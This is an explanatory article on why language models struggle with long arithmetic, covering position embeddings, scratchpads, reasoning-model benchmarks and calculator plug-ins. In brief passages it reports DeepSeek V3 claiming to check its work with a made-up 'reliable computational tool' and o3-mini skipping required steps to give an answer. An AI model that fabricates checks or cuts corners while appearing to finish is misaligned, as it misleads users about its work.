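To produce the digit after "b" in the answer, the model finds the digits after each "b" in the question, 7 and 6, and adds them. This works for numbers of any length, as long as the model has learned the labels. But the labels double the length of the answer, and so double the computation needed to produce it.

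Hints don't work reliably either. McLeish and colleagues report that Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) had to train on numbers of up to 40 digits to get good results at 100 digits. Some of their models were nearly perfect on 100-digit sums while others scored 0% at 90 digits, even though the models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. So even with a format that suits addition, whether a model learns a rule that works on longer numbers can depend on chance.

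McLeish and colleagues put each digit's place in the number into the embeddings instead of the text. Their scheme, Abacus, gives each digit an extra embedding for its place, so all units digits share one, all tens digits share another, and so on. The model can use these shared embeddings to match digits that belong in the same column.

By itself, this would fail on long numbers, because a model trained on 20-digit numbers would never have used the embedding for the 57th place. The researchers therefore start the count at a random value between 1 and 100 during training. If it starts at 40, the units digits get embedding 40, the tens digits get 41, and so on. Over many examples, the model is trained on all the embeddings and learns to rely only on whether digits have the same one. In testing, the count starts at 1.

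The method limits how long a number the model can handle. A 20-digit number whose count starts at 100 uses embeddings up to 119, and a 21-digit answer uses them up to 120. The researchers also report success only up to about 120 digits, though they could raise the limit by choosing a wider range of starting values.

They trained models with 16 layers on 20 million sums of up to 20 digits, which took one graphics processor 24 hours. They tested them on every combination of lengths up to 100 digits and averaged the results of three runs:

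| Model with Abacus embeddings | Accuracy on sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 92.9% |
| With reused layers and repeated input | 99.1% |

"Repeated input" means the question enters the network again at later layers. "Reused layers" means the numbers pass through the same block of layers more than once. Addition applies one rule to every column, so a network that repeats its steps may learn that rule more easily. The best version had eight layers and used them twice.

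Abacus worked for sums six times as long as those in training, compared with 2.5 times for the previous best method. The results were also consistent from run to run.

Shintani's model used a simplified version of McLeish and colleagues' digit embedding and scored close to zero on the longer layout. He trained it on two-digit numbers in one layout, whereas they mixed all lengths up to 20 and shifted the starting point. The embedding probably helps only when the training data also discourages the model from relying on absolute positions.

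Abacus helps only with lining up digits. Models trained to sort lists of numbers were 69% accurate on longer numbers with Abacus and 55% with FIRE, another way of encoding positions. On longer lists, they were 10% accurate with Abacus and 21% with FIRE.

For multiplication, the researchers trained models on numbers of up to 15 digits, and the models were nearly perfect within that range. They answered directly, and the numbers were far longer than those GPT-3 had trained on. But the researchers did not show that multiplication extends beyond the training range, as they had for addition, where the models handled numbers six times longer than those in training. They also trained no model on ordinary language. They showed that Abacus improves addition when combined with RoPE, the position encoding used in most leading open models, so it could in principle be added to one.

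### Why a small model gets stuck on four digits

Marking the columns helps a model find digits, but to compute a middle column of a product, the model must also combine many of them. Bai and colleagues studied this by training a two-layer transformer on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit multiplications. They wrote each number with its units digit first, and the training text contained only questions and answers.

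The model got about 81% of the individual digits right but less than 1% of the complete products. A model with 12 layers did no better. Both models learned the last two digits and the first one quickly, then the hundreds digit. Neither learned the four digits in between, even though these were the only remaining source of error and training kept adjusting the models to reduce that error.

The same two-layer network got all 1,000 test problems right when it was trained differently. At first the training text included written steps. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight tokens from the beginning of the steps, so the model had to do that part of the calculation without writing it out. Eventually only the question and answer remained, and after 13 passes the model gave direct answers. Two layers are therefore enough to hold a method for four-digit multiplication, and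 standard training fails because it doesn't find one.

Bai and colleagues then worked out what the successful model does. For each digit of the answer, it needs the column total, which is the sum of the digit products in that column plus the incoming carry. In 4,738 × 2,265, the products in the hundreds column are 7 × 5, 3 × 6 and 8 × 2, which add up to 69. The carry from the tens column is 6, so the total is 75. The model writes the 5 and carries the 7.

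In the first of the model's two layers, each attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the current token. For the hundreds column, the model stores 7 × 5 at the units digit of the second number, and 3 × 6 and 8 × 2 at its hundreds digit. These tokens are part of the question, so the model does this before it writes anything. When the model reaches the hundreds digit of the answer, the second layer collects the stored products from those tokens.

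A simple probe could read the column totals much more accurately from the model that succeeded than from the one that failed. When the researchers changed one digit of the question at a time, some changes that should have affected the middle digits of the failed model's answer did not.

The successful model arranges the ten digits in two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. This resembles the codes that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in language models. It also gives some support to Bolton and colleagues' suggestion that a separate code for odd and even numbers causes the parity pattern in multiplication errors, though the evidence comes from a much smaller network.

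To test their explanation, Bai and colleagues trained the two-layer model without any written steps but with a second objective. Besides predicting the answer, the model had to make the column totals readable from two of its attention heads. The training objective became

total loss = answer loss + λ × (average squared error of the column totals)

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The model reached 99% accuracy. One likely reason is that the column totals give more useful feedback than the answer digits. If the model estimates 74 when the total is 75, the squared error is small and shows which way to adjust. The answer loss only shows that a 4 should have been a 5, and a total of 14 or 94 would have given the same wrong digit.

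Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy is specific to multiplication, and they tested it on only one size of problem. A model that multiplies four-digit numbers perfectly with this remedy may still fail on five-digit ones.

Bai and colleagues conclude more broadly that standard training doesn't lead transformers to connect distant digits in the right way. That conclusion calls for caution, because the models of McLeish and colleagues learned much longer multiplications from questions and answers alone. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. McLeish and colleagues' twenty million examples, spread evenly over all combinations of lengths up to 15 digits, come to about 89,000 per combination, close to the 80,800 that Bai and colleagues used. But McLeish and colleagues included shorter problems, from which a model can learn digit products and carries before it learns to compute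 the middle columns of long ones. They also reused layers and used more computing power, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

### Multiplication with 321 parameters

If the distance between digits is the obstacle, rearranging them might remove it. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* tests this with binary numbers, which have only the digits 0 and 1. The two numbers run along the sides of a grid, and each cell holds the product of its row and column digits. A fixed rule then moves the products diagonally into a single column, where they add up, and passes the carries along that column. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours.

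In binary, 5 × 7 is 101 × 111. The products of the digits fall into five columns, whose totals from right to left are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The 2 becomes a 0 and carries a 1, which turns the next column's 1 into a 2. The same thing happens in the last two columns, and the final carry adds a sixth digit. The result is 100011, which is 35.

A small network with 321 parameters learned this rule in about 15 seconds from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits) without an error. The test used 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths.

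The network reuses its rule as many times as the problem requires, about once per binary digit. After every step, the program rounds each cell to a whole number, so a value of 0.97 becomes 1 again and small inaccuracies don't build up. The calculation by Dziri and colleagues does not apply here because the chance of an error at each step is effectively zero.

The result supports the paper's main point that multiplication doesn't require distant digits to interact directly. It is much weaker evidence of what a language model can learn, because the set-up supplies a large part of the solution. Before the network starts, the grid already contains every digit product in the right place for the rule. One input indicates whether the value in a cell is odd or even, which the network needs for binary carries. During training, the network also received the correct next state for every step, not just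 the final answer.

The grid did not help other kinds of network. The paper tried five alternatives, including three small transformers, with the same grid and training. The transformers learned to predict a single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. The paper's explanation is that a transformer spreads its attention over the whole grid, so what it learns on a small grid does not work on a larger one. These transformers had only two layers and 6,625 parameters, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

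The experiments are also limited to binary numbers. The author expects the rule to stay local in decimal but to need a more complex encoding, because the product of two digits can range from 0 to 81. A language model has to learn that more complex rule from numbers written in a single line, and the text it trains on often contains only the question and the answer.

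## How far does writing out the steps fix arithmetic?

Writing out the steps can make a model much more accurate. In tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right when it answered almost immediately and 97.8% when it reasoned at length first. But the longer reasoning used about 8,700 tokens per problem on average, and the other models tested gained much less.

### One multiplication, step by step

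*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks long multiplication into four small tasks: multiplying two digits, adding the carry, picking out one digit of a number, and placing a digit to the left of another number. One of its examples is 5,847 × 2. Working of this kind looks like this:

| Digit of 5,847 | Times 2 | Plus the carry | Write | New carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
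| 7 | 14 | 14 + 0 = 14 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 9 | 0 | 94 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 + 0 = 16 | 6 | 1 | 694 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 11 | none | 11,694 |

Each line needs one entry from the times tables and one small addition. As in a scratchpad for addition, the model reads the carry from the line above. Each digit of the multiplier needs its own pass, so 4,738 × 2,265 takes four passes and then an addition. Writing out the steps also gives the model more computation.

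Nye and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps also helps by making the model settle on a digit for each carry. Inside a network, a carry can be an imprecise value, like the noisy estimates that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B, and small errors in such values can build up from step to step. A written carry must be a 0 or a 1. The model may choose the wrong one, but the next step starts from a definite digit.

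Writing out the steps also reduces how much a model has to learn. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), a theoretical paper, breaks 4 × 23 into 4 × 2, a multiplication by 10, 4 × 3, and an addition. A model that knows these operations can reach 92 even if it has never seen a one-digit number multiplied by a two-digit number. According to the paper, the memory needed to multiply directly grows with the square of the number of digits, but it stays about the same when the model writes out the steps. Training may not achieve this in practice. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-3 learned the written steps for short multiplications but could not extend them to longer ones.

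### Scratchpads and worked examples

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on addition problems with up to eight digits. They tested the models on 10,000 problems of the same lengths, 1,000 with nine digits and 1,000 with ten. Above a certain size, the models that wrote a scratchpad learned to add, while those without one failed at every size. On the nine- and ten-digit problems, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, but those with one improved steadily as they got larger, so they did generalize to longer sums, though only by one or two digits.

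Writing out the steps helped less when each step involved more arithmetic. The researchers also asked models to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, with one line of working for each term. A 137-billion-parameter model that saw four solved examples improved from 8.8% to 20.1%, and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model improved from 31.8% to 50.7%. The working did not break up the terms, so at x = 9 a model still had to compute −7 × 81 in one step. This may be why so many answers were still wrong.

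Akyürek and Akyürek studied which parts of a scratchpad matter. They gave a version of GPT-3 three solved additions in the prompt and tested it on 100 sums of each length. With numbers in the usual format, the scratchpad didn't help. They attribute this to GPT-3's tokenizer, which did not split numbers into single digits, so a digit-by-digit method may not have matched what the model had learned. On the sums with separated digits, the model failed without a scratchpad and did much better with one, though it was still less accurate than on ordinary numbers.

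They then removed one part of the scratchpad at a time. Accuracy fell when the working no longer stated which digit to write and which to carry. It also fell without the reversed answer that the model wrote before the final one, or without the label showing which number in a column was the carry. Telling the model to start from the rightmost column made a noticeable difference, but calling the model "a perfect calculator" instead of "a robot" made almost none. The instruction "Let's think step-by-step", without any solved examples, failed. So in 2022 the benefit came from the details of the procedure, which the user had to supply.

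In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to word problems. Without further training, they gave models a prompt containing eight solved examples, with the reasoning written in ordinary sentences. One example starts with Roger's 5 tennis balls, adds two cans of 3, and works out 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model and of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly.

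On problems that take only one step, worked examples helped very little or lowered accuracy. This fits the idea that writing out the steps helps by dividing a calculation into parts, because a single step can't be divided. But word problems mostly test whether a model can choose the right operations, and their numbers are small, so gains on them are weak evidence that the method works for twenty-digit products.

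The researchers also tested whether the extra tokens alone were enough. They had the models write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed about the same as for direct answers, and it did so again when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer. The improvement therefore came from the content of what the models wrote before answering, not just from the extra tokens.

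Filler tokens may also help more recent models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that they improve the arithmetic of Claude Opus 4.5, including on four-digit multiplication. The gain has limits, though. The same paper finds that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out the steps, but even the leading models cannot solve five-digit ones.

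A detailed prompt did not make GPT-4 reliable on long multiplications either. The blog post *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023) describes a prompt that contained the full table of one-digit products and rules for splitting up larger ones, for example 31 × 2 = (30 + 1) × 2 = 60 + 2. With this prompt, GPT-4 could multiply three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. The writer points out that another prompt might have worked.

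### How reliable each step has to be

Working makes each step easier, but a long calculation needs almost every step to be right. If each step goes wrong independently with probability p and nobody corrects the errors, a 90% success rate on the 400 digit products of two 20-digit numbers requires

(1 − p)^400 = 0.9

which gives p ≈ 0.026%, or about one error in 3,800 steps. The requirement is much less strict for shorter numbers:

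| Digits in each number | Digit products | Highest error rate per step for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.66% |
| 9 | 81 | 0.13% |
| 13 | 169 | 0.062% |
| 20 | 400 | 0.026% |

This count leaves out the additions in the column formula that Bai and colleagues use. For two 20-digit numbers, the formula has about 400 additions on top of the 400 products. If the additions are as error-prone as the products, the error rate per step has to be half as high, about 0.013%.

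Checking relaxes the requirement. Suppose the model reviews each step and corrects a fraction d of its errors without introducing new ones. The error rate that matters is then

p × (1 − d)

With p = 0.1%, a model that never checks its work gets all 400 products right about 67% of the time. If it catches three out of four errors, the error rate falls to 0.025%, and it gets all 400 right about 90% of the time.

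A model can also check the finished answer. One old method, casting out nines, adds up the digits of each number repeatedly until a single digit is left. For 4,738 this gives 22 and then 4, and for 2,265 it gives 15 and then 6. Multiplying these single digits gives 4 × 6 = 24, which reduces to 6. The digits of the answer, 10,731,570, also add up to 24 and reduce to 6, so it passes the check. The check takes far fewer steps than the multiplication, but it misses some errors, such as two digits in the wrong order, and it doesn't show where a mistake is.

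If a check caught every wrong answer and the model then started again, accuracy would rise from 67% to 89% after a second attempt and 96% after a third. These figures hold only if the attempts fail independently, which they don't when a model consistently gets a step such as 7 × 8 wrong.

A model can also write what looks like a check without checking anything. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test of commercial models, S. Anand found that DeepSeek V3 double-checked its results and then cited a "reliable computational tool" it had made up.

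### From four digits to nine to thirteen

With reasoning models, users no longer had to supply the procedure. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, measured the effect on multiplication by charting accuracy for each combination of digit lengths. He said in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that GPT-4o had trouble even with four-digit numbers. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, struggled only with numbers longer than nine digits. When Deng tested o3-mini in early 2025, the limit was about 13 digits.

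Going from four digits to thirteen raises the number of digit products from 16 to 169, so the models could handle roughly ten times as many steps. Deng still called o1's limit "a major flaw". He argued that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit ones, but a model trained on products of up to nine digits typically can't.

How quickly accuracy falls as numbers get longer is better evidence of whether a model knows the procedure than the length at which it starts to fail. Even a person who knows the procedure and has a constant error rate per step would do worse on longer multiplications. If a model multiplies nine-digit numbers correctly 90% of the time and its error rate per step stays the same, it should still multiply 20-digit numbers correctly about 59% of the time. A much steeper fall would mean that the steps become less reliable on longer problems,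 or that the model stops carrying them all out.

In a larger comparison, Kreitner and colleagues gave eight leading models from 2025 500 multiplications of whole numbers and decimals, with up to 15 significant digits in each number. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. They tested each model at its maximum reasoning setting, its minimum, or both.

| Model | Correct with little or no reasoning | Correct with maximum reasoning | Tokens per problem with maximum reasoning |
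|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| GPT OSS 120B | not tested | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

The remaining two, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick, did not use reasoning and scored 23.2% and 15.6%.

Reasoning helped every model tested with and without it, but the amount of text each model wrote doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote over seven times as much as GPT OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model, and got less than a third as many answers right. The quality of the working seems to matter more than its length. GPT-5's 8,749 tokens are about 39 per digit product even in the longest problems, which leaves plenty of room for checking or starting again.

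The models needed less help with addition and subtraction, getting between 50% and 82.2% of problems right with little or no reasoning. GPT-5 rose from 76.6% to 98.4% with maximum reasoning. Even then, it struggled more with harder operations and reached 91.4% on division but only 46.8% on powers and roots, using more than 28,000 tokens per problem.

The commercial models' scores may be too high. The researchers told every model not to use a calculator or write a program, and the reasoning they saw looked like calculation by hand. But they couldn't see everything GPT-5 and Gemini did, so they treat the scores as an upper bound. The problems were also easier than exact multiplication in one respect, because the models had to get only half the digits right in a product that, for two 15-digit numbers, has up to 30.

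### Working that stops too early

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models wrote more as puzzles got harder, but past a certain difficulty they wrote less, even though they had room for more. In *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic*, Dalton (2025) looked for the same pattern in multiplication. He gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet pairs of equally long numbers to multiply, and varied both their length and the thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use for its working.

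Accuracy fell abruptly once the numbers reached a certain length. A larger token budget moved the drop to longer numbers but left the shape of the accuracy curve much the same. The amount of written working rose with the length of the numbers and then fell steeply, which Dalton calls "giving up". The model did not run out of room, since it never used more than about 3,000 tokens of a 4,096-token budget. Yet it did better with a budget of 8,192, even though it still used fewer than 4,096.

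Dalton concludes that reasoning models can't apply a procedure to arbitrarily long problems and probably rely on rules of thumb that fail on long ones. An abrupt fall in accuracy is evidence against a constant error rate per step. But a model that stops writing out the steps will also fail abruptly, even if it could have carried them out. His test can't distinguish between these explanations, and he adds that nobody outside Anthropic knows how Claude applies its budget.

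Some users replied to criticism of this kind that the models can do the work if someone insists. One of them asked o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, to explain the school method and then use it to multiply two 13-digit numbers. The model said that doing all the multiplications would take a long time, skipped some of them, and got the answer wrong. When the user told it to follow the method however long it took, it got the answer right. Another user saw DeepSeek's R1 look for a shortcut in the same situation and suggested that this happens because developers train reasoning models on puzzles with clever solutions, so the models learn that long mechanical work is usually the wrong approach.

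This explanation is plausible and would account for the shorter working that Dalton found, but the evidence for it is thin. Thirteen digits was close to o3-mini's limit in Deng's test, so a second attempt might have succeeded without the new instruction. Asking for every step doesn't always help, either. Another user asked o1 to show the school method in full, including the carries, and found that it could usually multiply five-digit numbers but not six-digit ones. That is well below the nine digits it managed in Deng's test, possibly because the prescribed layout was harder for o1 than its own.

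### What later training changes

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to make it useful, which is called post-training. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how post-training affects addition with the steps written out. He used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, because its developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The first copy had learned from example answers. The second had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and the final model had then been trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check.

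Dalton gave each copy 384 addition problems, split evenly among two, four and six digits. He asked once for only the answer and once for step-by-step reasoning, then compared accuracy on the problems where both replies finished within 2,048 tokens.

| Training so far | Answer only | With working | Problems compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 79.1% | 84.1% | 383 |
| Also comparisons between answers | 83.3% | 80.8% | 312 |
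| Also rewards for correct answers | 86.9% | 93.1% | 291 |

Only the final model's gain of 6.2 points is statistically significant. That gain is not significantly larger than the one in the copy trained only on examples, so it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning made writing out the steps more useful.

The final model often kept writing without reaching an answer, sometimes even with a very large budget. As a result, only 63 of its 128 six-digit problems could be included, compared with 127 for the copy trained only on examples. Unfinished working is no use to someone who needs the sum. If all the excluded problems counted as failures, the final model's accuracy would drop from 93.1% to about 71%, while the other copy's would stay at about 84%.

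To test writing the steps separately from using them, Dalton gave each copy the steps another copy had written and asked for the final answer. On 77 problems, all three copies were about equally accurate when given the same steps, and all did better with the final model's steps than with either of the others'. Post-training therefore seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to get an answer from them.

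He also tested whether the final model relies on the carries it writes. Preventing it from looking back at the sentence where it applied a carry disrupted the answer no more than blocking a random sentence. Blocking both that sentence and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, did more damage than blocking a random pair. The model could apparently recover the carry from either sentence. But the blocking also affected other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the lost carry may not be the only cause of the damage.

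Probes could read the carries about equally well in the copy trained on examples and in the final model, but the carries were harder to control. When Dalton tried to switch a carry by replacing internal values, one method produced the intended answer in 8 of 64 cases in the final model, and another never did. A probe may therefore read a carry from values that the model doesn't use to calculate.

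The final model was still sensitive to layout. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.3% when the digits of each number had a separator between them, and to 56.9% when it had to write the answer with the units first. Writing the units first had helped the small model that Lee and colleagues trained to do so, but a model trained on ordinary text has seen few examples of this order. Dalton used different sums for each format, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

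### Three perfect scores in 2026

When Anand updated his informal test in June 2026, three models made no mistakes: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Each model tries seven fixed multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 34 out of 35, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30, although in the tests by Balter and colleagues it began to fail only at about ten digits.

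In May 2025, no model had passed the nine-digit problem, and the best had solved the other six. That comparison exaggerates the progress because the program that scored the earlier test had rounded the correct 18-digit answer and may have marked a correct reply as wrong. Anand did not retest the older models.

Five correct answers to one nine-digit problem are also weak evidence of reliability. A model that solved it only 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in twenty. The problems are unusual too, since most of the numbers are runs of consecutive digits. 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 is the sort of product people post online, so a model may have seen the answer.

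Anand doesn't say whether the models reasoned before answering or had access to tools. They very probably reasoned first or used tools on the longer products, since *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* found that leading models can't multiply even five-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

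## Does giving the model a calculator solve the problem?

With a calculator, a language model can get plain sums and products right almost every time, as long as it uses the tool and copies the digits correctly. A calculator helps less with word problems, because the model still has to work out what to calculate.

### One product in four steps

Suppose a user asks for 4,738 × 2,265 and the model has access to a calculator.

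| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The model starts a tool call | It answers directly instead |
| Write | It writes 4738 × 2265 in the tool's format | It changes a digit, picks the wrong operation or makes a syntax error |
| Run | The calculator returns 10731570 | The calculator rounds the result or gives it in an awkward form |
| Copy | The model writes 10,731,570 in its reply | It drops or changes a digit |

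The calculator is separate from the model, which writes a call to it as ordinary text. The software running the model then pauses it, passes the expression to the calculator and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. Without this software, writing code doesn't help. Nothing ran the code that ChatGPT wrote for Fortnow, so its wrong answer went uncorrected until he ran the code himself.

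Copying takes far fewer steps than multiplying. For two 20-digit numbers, the model copies 40 digits into the calculator call and up to 40 back, instead of working out 400 digit products. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it would copy everything correctly 92% of the time, but get all the products right only 67% of the time. The real error rate for copying is probably much lower than 0.1%.

Copying can still fail in unusual cases. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, found that GPT-3 copied random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but couldn't reliably copy one digit repeated more than 30 times. They suspect the model finds its place by matching the last few digits, which doesn't work when all the digits are the same.

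GPT-3 was also given small programs that split numbers into digits, added one column and joined the results. It then added long numbers much better, but its accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer because it had to choose which digits to pass to each program. In another version, GPT-3 wrote only instructions such as "move left" and "add", and a cursor picked out the digits. Accuracy stayed at 100% for sums of up to 30 digits.

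### Calculator marks, programs and learned calls

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the GSM8K word problems and marked the calculations in the sample solutions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on these solutions. Whenever a model wrote a marked calculation, a calculator filled in the result instead of the model.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" trained all its models to use a calculator, so its main comparisons don't show how much the calculator added. The calculator clearly wasn't enough. From a rough extrapolation, the paper estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

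A calculator can't fix many of the errors that language models make on word problems, because those errors have nothing to do with calculation. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers to GSM8K problems from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. In 46% of them, the working was right apart from a small mistake, such as a miscalculation or a missing step. In the other 54%, the model had misunderstood the problem or written incoherent reasoning.

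In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted the model with a few problems solved in Python and had it write its own solution as a program. For the problem about Roger's tennis balls, the program sets his starting number to 5 and the number he buys to 2 × 3, then adds them. Python's output is the final answer, so the model doesn't have to copy it back. The model also doesn't have to decide whether to use a tool, because the prompt always leads it to write a program.

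The researchers used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Since half the numbers in GSM8K are between 0 and 8, they also made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits.

| Codex | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Written working | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Python program | 72.0% | 61.2% |

(The paper's text gives 20.1% and 61.5% for the last two GSM-Hard results.) Accuracy was about 6 points higher with the program than with written working when the numbers were mostly small, and 38 points higher when they were large. Gao and colleagues compared the written working for two versions of 25 questions, one with the large number and one without. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the errors came from the arithmetic.

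The score with programs also fell by 11 points on GSM-Hard. Python multiplies large numbers as reliably as small ones, so Codex probably wrote worse programs for some questions, or the new numbers made those questions confusing. On the original GSM8K, a majority vote over 40 programs per problem raised accuracy to 80.4%, only a year after the estimate of 10^16 parameters.

PAL left open how a model could learn when to use a tool. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had GPT-J insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. They ran the calls and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. If L₀ is the model's prediction error without the result and L₁ its error with the result, they kept a call when

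L₀ − L₁ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold they chose. In a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, the call 400 / 1400 returns 0.29, which helps the model predict "29%". Another call divided 85 patients by 23, although the 23 was a percentage. The result didn't help with the next words, so the rule removed the call.

They then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls and tested it on three collections of word problems:

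| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5% | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 14.8% | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| Toolformer | 40.4% | 29.4% | 44.0% |
| GPT-3, no tools | 14.0% | 10.0% | 19.8% |

The two Toolformer rows show the calculator's effect most clearly because they come from the same model. Toolformer used the calculator on 97.9% of the problems, but the researchers had encouraged this by starting a call whenever the call marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. On a test of factual knowledge, requiring the marker to be the most likely token reduced the share of questions with a call from 98.1% to 40.3%. Whether the model called a tool also often depended on the exact wording of the input.

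### GPT-4 with plug-ins

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to outside tools. One was Wolfram Alpha, which does calculations and looks up scientific data. In July OpenAI added Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 write and run Python programs.

In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 new problems with each plug-in. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI at the time.

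| Problems | Wolfram Alpha | Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical problems by Davis | 8.25 | 10 |
| 53 problems that need no calculation | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| 20 numerical problems by Aaronson | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Random guessing would score about 22.6 on the 53 calculation-free problems. Davis and Aaronson call the scores "meaningless in themselves" because their choice of problems was arbitrary. They also ran few tests on GPT-4 without plug-ins, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the tools helped. It is mainly useful for its detailed record of what went wrong.

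GPT-4 sometimes didn't use the tool it was given. It got a compound interest problem wrong when it had Code Interpreter but did the calculation itself, and got it right when it passed the calculation to Wolfram Alpha. At other times it couldn't write a request that worked. It sent Wolfram Alpha 40 unsuccessful requests for the date of the Hundred Years' War, a date it can give without a plug-in.

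Correct results caused trouble too. Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction for one probability problem, with more than 1,500 digits in its numerator and denominator. GPT-4 couldn't estimate its value and didn't request a decimal. In another problem, Wolfram Alpha gave the right distance in metres, but eight further calls failed to convert it to astronomical units.

However, these failures explain only a minority of the wrong answers. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 got 23 of Davis's 32 numerical problems completely wrong. According to the published results, it misunderstood the problem, analysed it wrongly or used the wrong formula in 19 of them.

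Davis and Marcus, in *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*, reported that GPT-4 with either plug-in could reliably multiply two eight-digit numbers but could not reliably solve word problems, even those with simple mathematics. They expected developers to fix some faults in the connection between model and tool, but concluded that reliable tool use was "far from trivial" and might require major innovation.

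### How that conclusion has aged

OpenAI stopped supporting plug-ins in April 2024, after building the ability to run Python into GPT-4 itself. That autumn, Davis gave the same 105 problems to o1-preview, an early version of o1 (*Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, 2024). The model solved 24 of his 32 numerical problems, 48 of the 53 that needed no calculation, and 18 of Aaronson's 20.

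The improvement is large, although Davis marked a little generously, counting two of the 32 answers as right despite describing an error in each. The problems had also been online for a year, but he doubts this made much difference.

Davis doesn't mention o1-preview using any tools, and some of its mistakes suggest that it worked without them. It lost a factor of π² during a calculation, and it gave a list of lunar eclipses, attributed to NASA, that didn't match NASA's dates. Most of the progress therefore seems to have come from better reasoning about the problems. Davis and Marcus had seen turning words into mathematics as the more fundamental obstacle, and models got much better at it within about a year, though o1-preview still struggled with spatial problems.

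More recently, Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on long additions and found that running code made it far more accurate. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the tool or because it miscopied the result.

So two of the faults from 2023 remained, even on a task where the right program is obvious. But the test covers only one model with code execution, and it doesn't address the harder claim about word problems. Even without a better model, developers can avoid the copying error by showing the program's output directly, as PAL did.

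### Does it count if the calculator does the work?

If the aim is a correct answer, it makes sense to judge the model and its tools together. People also use calculators for long multiplications, and a user who needs a total doesn't care which part of the system produced it. Gao and colleagues present combining a language model with Python as a step towards more general and robust reasoning. Davis likewise compares o1-preview with a strong mathematics or physics student who has a calculator and Wikipedia.

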